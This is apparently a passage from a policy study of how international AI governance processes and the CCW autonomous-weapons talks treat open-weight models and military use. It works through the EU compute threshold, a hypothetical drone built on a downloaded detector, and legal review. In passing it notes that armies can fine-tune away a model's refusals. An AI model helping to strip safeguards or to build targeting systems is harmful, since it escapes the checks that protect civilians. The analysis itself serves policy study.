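Governments have also set up processes to deal with AI in general, most of them since 2023. These processes concentrate only partly on closed frontier models. Several single out the most capable models, and some call for steps that only a supplier in control of its model can take, which would help little once an army has downloaded a model. But none covers closed models alone, and quite a few encourage open release. Armed forces are left out more consistently, since the binding texts exclude them and most of the voluntary ones do not address them.

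### Three questions for each process

We can distinguish these possibilities by asking whether the process singles out frontier models, whether its duties assume that a supplier keeps control of the model, and whether it excludes military use.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments in Seoul. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. The G7 group of rich democracies wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Government testing bodies such as Britain's AISI formed an international network in 2024.

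Two of the processes produced binding law. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature the same year. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. China published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and an action plan that builds on it in July 2025.

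| Process | Singles out frontier models? | Duties presuppose a supplier in control? | Excludes military use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes: "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" | Partly: frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" | No, but does not mention it |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Yes: "frontier AI models and systems" | Partly: testing comes before release, and security covers "unreleased model weights" | No, but does not mention it |
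| Paris summit statement, 2025 | No: AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" | No duties on suppliers | No, but a separate declaration covered weapons |
| New Delhi summit declaration, 2026 | No: mainly about access and wider use | No duties on suppliers | No, but does not mention it |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Yes: "the most advanced AI systems" | Largely: developers should deal with "patterns of misuse, after deployment" | No, but does not mention armed forces |
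| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Mostly: general-purpose AI, with an emphasis on new capabilities | No duties, but warns that open weights "cannot be recalled once released" | No, but has no chapter on military use |
| Network of government institutes, since 2024 | Yes: "Advanced AI" is part of its present name | No duties on suppliers | No, and some members work with defence bodies |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Partly: extra duties for models "with systemic risk" | Partly: most duties come before release, some after | Yes: systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
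| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | No: "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" | No: the duties fall on states | Yes: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" |
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | No: "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI in general | No duties on suppliers | Yes: both mandates cover non-military uses only |
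| Chinese initiative and action plan, 2023 and 2025 | No: AI in general | No duties on suppliers | No: the 2023 initiative urges caution in military AI |

### Frontier does not mean closed

The general AI governance processes focused most on frontier models at the start. The governments at Bletchley Park were worried about general-purpose models whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models at the time, and about misuse in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The companies in Seoul used nearly the same definition. Neither definition mentions whether developers publish the weights.

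The wording still affects open-weight models, in ways the drafters may not have intended. The Bletchley definition refers to "today's most advanced models". Read literally, that sets the bar at the level of November 2023, which any strong open-weight model of 2026 easily clears. The Seoul definition refers to "the most advanced models" without a date, so the bar rises as models improve. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so a strict reader could place nearly all of them just below the frontier. A developer would not be credible making that argument about a model that can write working cyber exploits, but the definition does not rule it out.

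Small models, whether open or closed, are a clearer omission. A process that covers only the most capable models will miss drone object detectors and the Llama model behind ChatBIT.

The summits later moved away from frontier systems. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), describes how France and India renamed the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit to broaden it beyond safety and catastrophic risk. The organisers did not invite Bengio to present his safety report in the official programme, although he discussed it at side events. Companies had no clear opportunity to account for the promises they had made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with extreme risks, urged states not to sign the final statement. Critics of the earlier focus welcomed the new programme because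 it covered energy use and the poor performance of many models in languages other than English.

The network of government institutes has also renamed itself a network for "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", dropping "safety" but keeping the interest in powerful models. Its members often test open ones. For their first joint exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes chose Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model Meta had published. An open-weight model suits such work because every institute can run an identical copy without asking the developer for access.

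### The EU's threshold, worked out

The EU AI Act has the most precise rule on when an open model counts as dangerous. The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they release the model under a free and open-source licence and make the weights public.

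That exemption ends at "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. Above that line, every provider must test its model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not the weights are open. The Act presumes systemic risk once the developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model. A common estimate of that number is:

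training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek made R1 from V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The further training that produced R1 was small by comparison.

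The model that Chinese military tenders name most often therefore falls below the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. ChatBIT's base model, if it was Llama 2, was trained with about a sixtieth of the threshold amount of computing. Amazon's Ergo, which uses 55 billion parameters per token, would cross the threshold if trained on around 30 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a model of its generation. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. But as developers get more ability out of less computing, a fixed threshold catches fewer of the models that matter.

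### Duties that only a controlling supplier can meet

Most of the texts combine a duty to test a model before release, which suits open and closed publishers equally well, with duties to monitor how customers use the model or to fix it afterwards, which suit open publishers less well.

The Hiroshima code fits closed suppliers better than publishers of open weights. It recommends that developers monitor for misuse after deployment and take appropriate action, which a publisher of weights can do only on its own hosted service. It also recommends securing model weights. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a group of companies volunteered to share anonymised statistics about how people use their models, but a publisher has no such statistics for copies that run inside a defence ministry.

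The companies in Seoul were more careful. They promised to set thresholds for severe risk before releasing a model, and not to develop or deploy it if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to protect "unreleased" weights, a wording which shows that at least one participant had open release in mind. Meta, Mistral and Zhipu, which all publish weights, signed. If they take the promise about thresholds seriously, it should restrict them more than it restricts a closed supplier, because their safeguards have to survive an opponent who can retrain the model.

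There is little sign that publishers of open-weight models have taken the Seoul commitments very seriously. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral offered only a framework for filtering inputs, with no further testing of capabilities. One company can publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release, and outsiders cannot check whether either followed its own rules. DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Chinese military units have requested by name, were not among the sixteen companies that made the commitments in Seoul.

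The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, explicitly addresses open models. The drafters acknowledged that an open publisher can hardly monitor misuse after release, and encouraged such publishers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. They also excused a developer from the code's measures against theft of its weights if somebody has already published a more capable model, since a thief would gain little.

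The code spells out what a safe release involves, but the publishers of most of the strongest open weights have not signed it. According to Bruun and colleagues, most major Western developers had signed by January 2026, including Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, and no Chinese company had signed. The Act still applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, whether or not it has signed the code.

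The code also calls for developers to assess four risks by default: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. Military hacking units could use a model's hacking abilities, and propaganda units could use its ability to manipulate people. The code does not require anyone to assess whether a model gives sound advice on targets or how it behaves inside a command system.

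### Several texts favour open models

International bodies have paid attention to open-weight models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has a section on them. It says that open weights help researchers and countries with fewer resources, but also warns about removable safeguards and unmonitored use. The 2025 edition also examined the risks, and governments of very different kinds nominated experts to advise on both editions.

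Others go further and recommend openness. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, includes open AI models among the "digital public goods" that help countries develop. The Paris statement endorses open-source AI for the public, although Özcan and colleagues complain that it doesn't distinguish advanced models from the rest. The New Delhi declaration lists open-source applications among the ways to spread AI. China's 2023 initiative called for countries to share AI technology with the public on open-source terms. Open-source models are also on the agenda of the UN's Global Dialogue.

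Much of this enthusiasm comes from governments that have no leading AI company. They can adapt an open model to their languages and run it without paying a foreign supplier, and they fear missing out more than misuse. IT-Online reports that more than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written views to the first Global Dialogue, held in July 2026. Governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others put safety first. Governments that want wider access to AI have little reason to mention that armies also benefit from open models.

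Özcan and colleagues also surveyed national rules and found few that dealt with open release of powerful models. The Biden administration set reporting requirements for advanced developers in 2023, but President Trump revoked them in January 2025, leaving voluntary guidance on managing risk. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models, but concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain tested advanced models through its institute but had no specific framework for open ones. They concluded that rules addressing both advanced capability and open weights "remain a niche". The American AI Action Plan, released after they wrote, explicitly encourages open-weight release.

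### A UN vote in November 2026

Open technology became a point of dispute at the UN in November 2026. Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and says the draft left out military uses. The sponsors wanted to review the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, and to affirm the UN's central role in AI discussions.

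The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release figures given in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian outlets reported 42 abstentions. The Assembly was due to consider the draft in plenary in December, so it was still a committee text early that month.

Most of the stated objections concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process before states had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural, and Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the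 next Global Dialogue.

The American objection was probably at least partly about open models. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian diplomat Dmitry Chumakov listed "excessive attention" to open-source technology among the complaints his delegation had heard during the negotiations. He said that Russia had then removed the most disputed provisions. His account is self-serving, since he was explaining why so many states still voted against the draft, but he seems unlikely to have invented that particular complaint.

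Delegates argued over whether the UN should promote open technology, in a text that had already excluded armed forces from its scope. Nobody reported an objection that open models might help an enemy. The United States supports open-weight models at home, so its complaint was presumably about the UN favoring one kind of technology, or about who was proposing it.

### What the exclusions cover

The EU AI Act's military exclusion covers only AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, "with or without modification". A French company that publishes a general-purpose model for everyone must still do whatever the Act requires of open publishers, because the model also has civilian uses. If the French army downloads that model and fine-tunes it to sort intelligence reports, the Act does not cover the army's system.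 The Act also does not cover a contractor who fine-tunes the same model and sells the result only to armed forces. If a police force later adopts the contractor's product for law enforcement, the Act applies again.

The EU therefore regulates whoever publishes the weights but not the armed forces that use them. This division might be sensible if another body regulated the armed forces. It also means that only the publisher's duties under the Act have any bearing on military use, and those duties are lightest for open models below the threshold.

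The Council of Europe's convention excludes national defence altogether. For national security, a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention, but it must still act consistently with international law, including its human-rights obligations. A government could still choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. The convention would otherwise be well suited to open-weight models because it places its duties on states rather than suppliers, and a state knows what its own agencies are running even when the model's publisher does not.

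Bruun and colleagues describe "a clear separation" at the UN between civilian and military AI. The Scientific Panel has 40 members and must issue an annual report, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* quotes as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Even with a wider mandate, the panel could not have restricted any army, but it could have collected badly needed evidence on how armies use open-weight models.

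The voluntary texts rarely exclude armed forces explicitly. The ministers in Seoul discussed weapons, but they worried that a frontier model might help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological ones. The Hiroshima code raises similar concerns. Both texts consider misuse by criminals or terrorists, and neither mentions that a state's own forces might use AI badly.

China's 2023 initiative is an exception. It encourages open-source sharing and also asks governments, especially major powers, to be prudent in developing and using military AI. The short document does not connect the two points, and neither is binding.

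### Why negotiators left armed forces out

In the AI Act's preamble, EU lawmakers explained that the EU treaties make national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". For military uses, they added that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" where lethal force is involved. The Council of Europe's reason was its 1949 founding statute, which places national defence outside the organisation's remit. The convention repeats this nearly word for word.

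Governments excluded more from the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention than the limits of legal competence required, most likely because they wanted to leave their intelligence services unrestricted. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. National governments later widened the exclusion to cover defence and national security in general, although the EU treaties had not changed. The Council of Europe's statute mentions national defence but not national security, so it did not require the convention's national security exclusion.

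The EU has also become less strict about separating civilian and military AI when it wants to promote the technology. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, it made defence one of eleven flagship sectors and promised to speed up AI for command and control. Bruun and colleagues call this a departure from the EU's traditional separation of the two fields. Funding a technology is a different power from regulating it, but the strategy makes it harder to argue that military AI is outside the EU's remit.

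The desire for agreement best explains the military exclusions at the UN. A lack of legal authority cannot explain them, because the UN Charter expressly allows the General Assembly to consider disarmament and the regulation of armaments. The Assembly's first two resolutions on AI, led by the United States and China respectively in 2024, covered only systems "in the non-military domain". Members adopted both without a vote, as they did the terms of the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Either country would have found it hard to sponsor a text that could lead to questions about its own forces.

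Negotiators seldom publish such bargains, so the evidence for this is circumstantial, and leaving out armed forces has not prevented disputes for long. AP (2026) reported that the United States strongly objected when the Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, and Russia's November draft drew 57 votes against. In December 2025, the Assembly passed a separate resolution on military AI by a large majority, over American and Russian opposition. Members can evidently take up the subject when they are willing to proceed without those two powers, so avoiding it helps only if they want everyone to agree.

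The third explanation is that disarmament bodies were already dealing with military AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), a review of a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes separate expert communities for civilian AI, military AI and the most advanced AI. The military community came first. Campaigners formed a committee on robot arms control in 2009, and a UN human-rights expert called for a moratorium on robotic weapons in 2013. By the time of the Bletchley summit, diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW for almost a decade.

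At the UN, the Second Committee deals with development and the First Committee with disarmament, and different diplomats usually sit in each. When the Assembly adopted China's AI resolution in 2024, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called the military side of AI important and pointed to the talks on autonomous weapons. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that he also supported a possible Assembly resolution on military AI. The Paris summit also handled military AI separately. On the day it issued its general statement, a group of states adopted a separate declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

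A division of labour justifies an exclusion only if the other body covers what the first leaves out. A general-purpose model that anybody can download is neither civilian nor military until someone uses it. Civilian negotiators can call its military use a disarmament question, while disarmament diplomats can call its release a technology policy question, and both would be right about their own mandates. This may also suit governments that want freedom of action for their armies and those that want to promote open technology, since each can leave the difficult overlap to somebody else.

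Limits on legal competence are therefore a sound explanation for the Council of Europe's exclusion of defence and a partial one for the EU's. The wider national-security clauses look more like concessions made to win governments' consent. At the UN, the division of labour and the wish for consensus probably reinforced each other.

### Which omission matters more

If the EU kept its military exclusion but applied its systemic-risk duties to every open-weight publisher, publishers would test more models before release. Some might also remove dangerous material from the training data, as Moonshot did with hacking data. Armies would download slightly less capable models, but they could still fine-tune away any refusals, as Scale AI did with Llama, and no one would learn how they used the models afterward.

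Suppose instead that the EU left its rules for publishers unchanged but dropped the military exclusion. That alone would do little, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers fields such as employment and policing but not targeting. If lawmakers added military uses to the list, European forces would have to assign people to oversee these systems, monitor how they work and keep logs. These duties fall on the user, so they apply as easily to a downloaded model as to one that a supplier hosts, and an army can comply without the publisher's help.

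This comparison suggests that the military exclusions matter more than the attention to closed models in the binding texts, but less in the voluntary codes. The Seoul and Hiroshima texts contain no military exclusion, but they place almost all their expectations on developers. Armies were not asked to sign them, even though an army that adapts open weights in effect becomes the developer of its own system.

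Jurisdiction and membership limit what either correction could achieve. The EU cannot regulate what the PLA runs in China, and neither China nor the United States takes its military rules from the G7 or the Council of Europe. China signed the Bletchley and Paris texts, but neither is binding, and Chesterman describes international responses to AI as "overwhelmingly non-binding". Of these processes, only the UN's include every major military power as a matter of course, but their mandates rule the subject out.

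## Would rules on autonomous weapons reach the open-weight model inside one?

The CCW expert group can discuss armed forces freely because weapons are its whole subject. Its draft rules would apply to an autonomous weapon whether it runs on a downloaded model or a contractor's. They would regulate what the weapon can do and how a force uses it, but they would place no duty on whoever published the model and would not apply when the same model only advises an officer. The draft rules are not binding, and in November 2026 the CCW's members gave the group two more years to write "an instrument" without deciding whether it will be a treaty.

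### What the draft regulates

From 2024 to 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), kept a draft text and revised it as states commented. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and "technological components" that is able to find, choose and attack a target with no human operator stepping in during those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand, or if it only destroys objects.

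A vision model inside such a weapon is one of the "technological components", but the December draft does not address where the model came from. It does not contain the terms "open-source", "open-weight", "dual-use" or "software". The closest provisions are a clause on bias in data sets and another on machine learning during a mission. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commented on a later draft from July, also omits "open-source", "open-weight" and "dual-use". The ICRC does warn that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people. The warning concerns finished weapons, and the ICRC proposes banning that type of weapon.

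Türkiye came closer to the subject on 4 September 2026, the last day of the talks. Its delegate said that nobody should read the group's report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". The quotation comes from a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, which the UN does not treat as an official record. Türkiye was worried about having to open up closed software, the reverse of the problem open weights pose.

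Leaving the type of software out of the definition makes sense, because a definition tied to one kind of model would soon be out of date, and a state could escape it by switching to another kind. Nigeria supported the definition because it was functional and "technologically neutral", according to another United Nations transcript.

The group adopted its final report by consensus that night, after stopping the clock. Human Rights Watch (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, called the report "significantly watered down" and blamed certain states, including Russia and the United States. The main changes that bear on software are these:

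| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that "can identify, select, and engage a target" | Kept, and worded as what a system "is capable of" |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that no one could use lawfully | Left out |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No reference to design or development |
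| Technical qualities | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | No reference to any of the four |
| Legal review | States should review new weapons and significant changes to old ones | Kept, subject to each state's own obligations |

On 3 September, the chair dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. According to the transcript of that day's meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia had wanted the text to mention the risk that autonomous weapons are diverted to other users.

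Even if the paragraph had been kept, it would not have covered published weights. A file of weights on a website is not a combination of weapons and components, so a company that publishes the file does not transfer an autonomous weapon. The paragraph would have mattered when a state gave finished munitions to an armed group. The removal of "design and development" probably matters more for open models, because those words would have applied to engineers who fine-tune a downloaded model for a weapon.

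### Two munitions, one with a downloaded model

Suppose an army has two loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Both have the same airframe, warhead, camera and processor. One came complete from a contractor, with the contractor's closed vision model. The army's engineers wrote the software for the other, using an open-weight object detector they downloaded and fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled pictures of armoured vehicles. A commander sends each munition over four square kilometres of countryside for twenty minutes, set to attack any armoured vehicle it finds.

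Both munitions meet the definition. In den Bosch put on record that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do. Meeting the definition does not make either munition illegal, because the prohibitions are in separate paragraphs. Several delegations stressed this point, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' newsletter on the talks. The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. For example, they rule out inherently indiscriminate weapons and attacks whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit.

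The definition leaves out some weapons that use the same detector. Going by the chair's explanation, it seems to exclude a weapon that attacks only targets personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot marked on a screen, as many in Ukraine do, would then not count. But an army that has the weights and the surrounding code could make that drone search for vehicles itself, perhaps in a few days and with no visible change to the hardware. With a contractor's closed system, the army would usually have to ask the contractor for the change.

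The two munitions differ very little on human control. Under the December draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and make sure they can deactivate the weapon in time. Engineers normally build such limits into the control software around the model, so it does not matter who trained the model. Under the draft, states should also ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning". Neither munition learns in flight. The clause permits engineers to fine-tune the open model between missions, because people are then making the change.

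International humanitarian law also requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, argues that a person who picks the target can complete this duty before launching the weapon, but someone who leaves the choice to the weapon cannot complete it when activating it. In both of our cases, the commander therefore relies on knowing beforehand how well the model tells a tank from a tractor. That knowledge has to come from legal review and testing, where the model's origin starts to matter.

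### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the main rule on new weapons. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not, although the US Department of Defense reviews its weapons under its own policy. No state has to publish its reviews, and only a minority of states are known to have a standing procedure for them.

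The CCW draft repeats the duty in softer terms and extends it to modified weapons. Under the draft, states "should" review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Türkiye stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations, so the final report does not oblige Türkiye to do anything new.

When the army buys a munition from a contractor, the purchase gives its lawyers an obvious occasion for a review. There is no purchase when its engineers download a detector and build it into a munition in a workshop, and the lawyers may never hear of it. The research institute SIPRI presented work on procurement at a meeting during the March 2026 talks. According to the summary published by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, procurement is when states specify how people and machines will interact and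 carry out legal reviews. A model that never goes through procurement could miss both steps. The legal duty exists in both cases, but the army is more likely to overlook it for the munition it built itself.

It is also unclear which fine-tuned versions count as significant modifications if engineers retrain the detector every two weeks because the enemy has changed its camouflage. In September the chair chose "material" to describe such changes throughout the text because he found terms like "substantially" ambiguous, but "material" seems no clearer. An army could reasonably set a numerical rule, such as requiring a new review whenever the error rate on a fixed set of pictures changes by more than a set amount.

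### Testing and responsibility

Open weights make some tests easier. The army can run its own open-weight model on a million recorded frames without asking anyone, but it may be allowed to run only the tests in the contract on a contractor's model. With some open detectors, the engineers can also examine the original training data. The standard versions of YOLO, for example, were trained on a public collection of images, which the engineers could check for farm machinery. A contractor may regard its training data as a trade secret, and the December draft mentions "commercial restrictions on proprietary information" when it encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews.

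The amount of testing is the same for both munitions, and it is large. If a model has a chance p of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank at each encounter, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the model makes a mistake less than once in a thousand trials, the army needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake, under conditions like those of the battlefield. A model that erred once in a thousand trials on average would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. Once the engineers fine-tune the model again, the old trials are no longer proof of how it behaves, and strictly the army should start over. A contractor that updates its model has the same problem, but it probably releases fewer versions and tests each one for several customers.

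Open weights also help the enemy. Anyone can download the original detector and search for paint patterns that make it miss a tank or see one where there is none. These patterns often work on fine-tuned versions too. To do the same to the contractor's model, an enemy would probably have to capture a munition and extract the weights, or guess at a similar model.

Suppose each munition hits a tractor and kills the driver. In both cases, the army's state is responsible for its forces' conduct, and the commander's criminal liability depends on what he knew and intended. The December draft adds that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and that states must have effective ways to investigate such incidents. The army can demand records and a correction from the contractor, and perhaps compensation if the contract provides for it. The publisher of the open detector has no contract with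 the army and usually disclaims liability in its licence.

Investigators of the home-built munition need the army to have kept the exact weights it used and the pictures it trained them on. If it did, they may learn more than a contractor would have shown them. If the engineers overwrote the weights at the next update, nobody can reconstruct why the model classified the target as a tank. A firm requirement of traceability might have made armies keep such records, but the group removed the word "traceability".

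Some AI researchers want the rules to cover model behaviour in much more detail. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation* (2025), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that current frameworks fail to distinguish weapons that use modern AI from older, far more predictable autonomous weapons. They propose a definition based on behaviour, and want AI researchers to help draft and apply the rules. Their approach would include the risk that a model fails in conditions absent from its training. It would still treat our two munitions alike, I think rightly, because a closed detector can fail in the snow as badly as an open one.

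### The same model in a headquarters

Now suppose the army runs the downloaded detector on a server at headquarters to mark armoured vehicles in drone video. A second program ranks the vehicles and recommends which to strike. An officer looks at each recommendation and approves it, and an artillery battery fires. If the model mistakes a tractor for a tank and the officer does not notice, the strike still kills the driver.

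The CCW draft does not cover this system because an officer intervenes between the selection of the target and the attack, and the software is not functionally integrated with the gun. This is true whether the officer studies the picture for ten minutes or ten seconds. The draft's request that states reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests, applies only to autonomous weapons. Officers who approve a long list of recommendations are at least as exposed to this bias.

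An army can also combine the two kinds of system in a way that seems to avoid the definition. The headquarters software proposes twelve vehicles, the officer accepts the list, and the army loads it into munitions that attack only those twelve. If accepting a list means that the personnel have "themselves determined" the targets, neither the software nor the munitions count as autonomous weapons, even though software did most of the selecting. The chair's statement does not settle how much thought a person must give a target to have determined it.

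International humanitarian law still applies to the officer, and some lawyers argue that such software is a "means or method of warfare" that needs an Article 36 review. But the gap in the CCW draft is especially large for open-weight models, because nearly all the documented military work with open language models, such as ChatBIT and Defense Llama, concerns analysis, planning and advice. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider talks on military AI held elsewhere.

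### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's mandate ran until the end of 2026, so the CCW's 128 member states had to decide what to do with its text at their Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes a proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to negotiate a new protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027. The seven states named no specific prohibitions but wanted negotiators to build on the September text. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028.

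Counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations by September. Of these, 70 were CCW members with a vote, or 55% of the membership. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The group puts worldwide support at 130 countries, a figure quoted in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), and says that only about a dozen oppose an instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. Under the consensus rule, a single opponent can block a binding instrument.

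Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that Russia held up the conference's opening day with a dispute over the rights of observers. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. He favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. On Friday the drafters tried a "framework protocol", then a plain "protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they proposed that the expert group "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the group's task was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

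The group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished, according to JURIST, a legal news service. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate. The group has moved from collecting elements to drafting an instrument, but any member can still block the text and, later, its conversion into a treaty.

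A non-binding instrument might help somewhat with weapons that use downloaded models. Armies that build their own munitions need to know when to repeat a review and how to test each version, and written guidance would help those that want to comply, though it would not restrain those that don't.

### Why Russia and the United States objected

In a statement transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI and that "we do not see any convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. Russia wanted the expert group to continue, but as "a forum for discussions".

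The example of the two munitions partly supports this argument, because most of the duties in it come from existing law. But existing law does not specify how much testing is enough or whether a fine-tuned model needs a new review. Austria warned at the same meeting that without common rules there would be a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If Russia's only concern were to avoid new obligations, it could have accepted negotiations to write down the existing ones. Løvold reports talk among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

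JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. It had been blunter in 2025, when it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation's objection to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. That objection was to a different text, so it shows the United States' attitude to such processes but not its detailed case against a protocol. Critics blame the United States and Russia equally for what happened in November. The evidence about the final hours points mainly to Russia, although the United States had also helped to weaken the text in September.

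Neither Russia nor the United States has a veto in the General Assembly. On 29 October, 163 countries voted there for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The date suggests that this was the vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and normally sends its texts to the full Assembly in December. The committee's first such resolution received 164 votes in 2023, so support is very broad but has not grown. Many of the 163 countries may not be ready to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, even though they would not need Russian or American consent to do so. Russia told the September meeting that taking the subject to any other forum would be "counterproductive".

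## What have the UN General Assembly and the REAIM summits said about openly released models?

Neither the UN General Assembly nor the REAIM summits have adopted a rule on openly released models, though both consider all military uses of AI, including the advisory software that the CCW leaves out. States mostly raise the subject indirectly, through concerns about AI spreading to armed groups or armies adapting civilian products. The principles they have agreed on cover much of what an army does with a downloaded model, but very little about its release.

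### The General Assembly's first resolution

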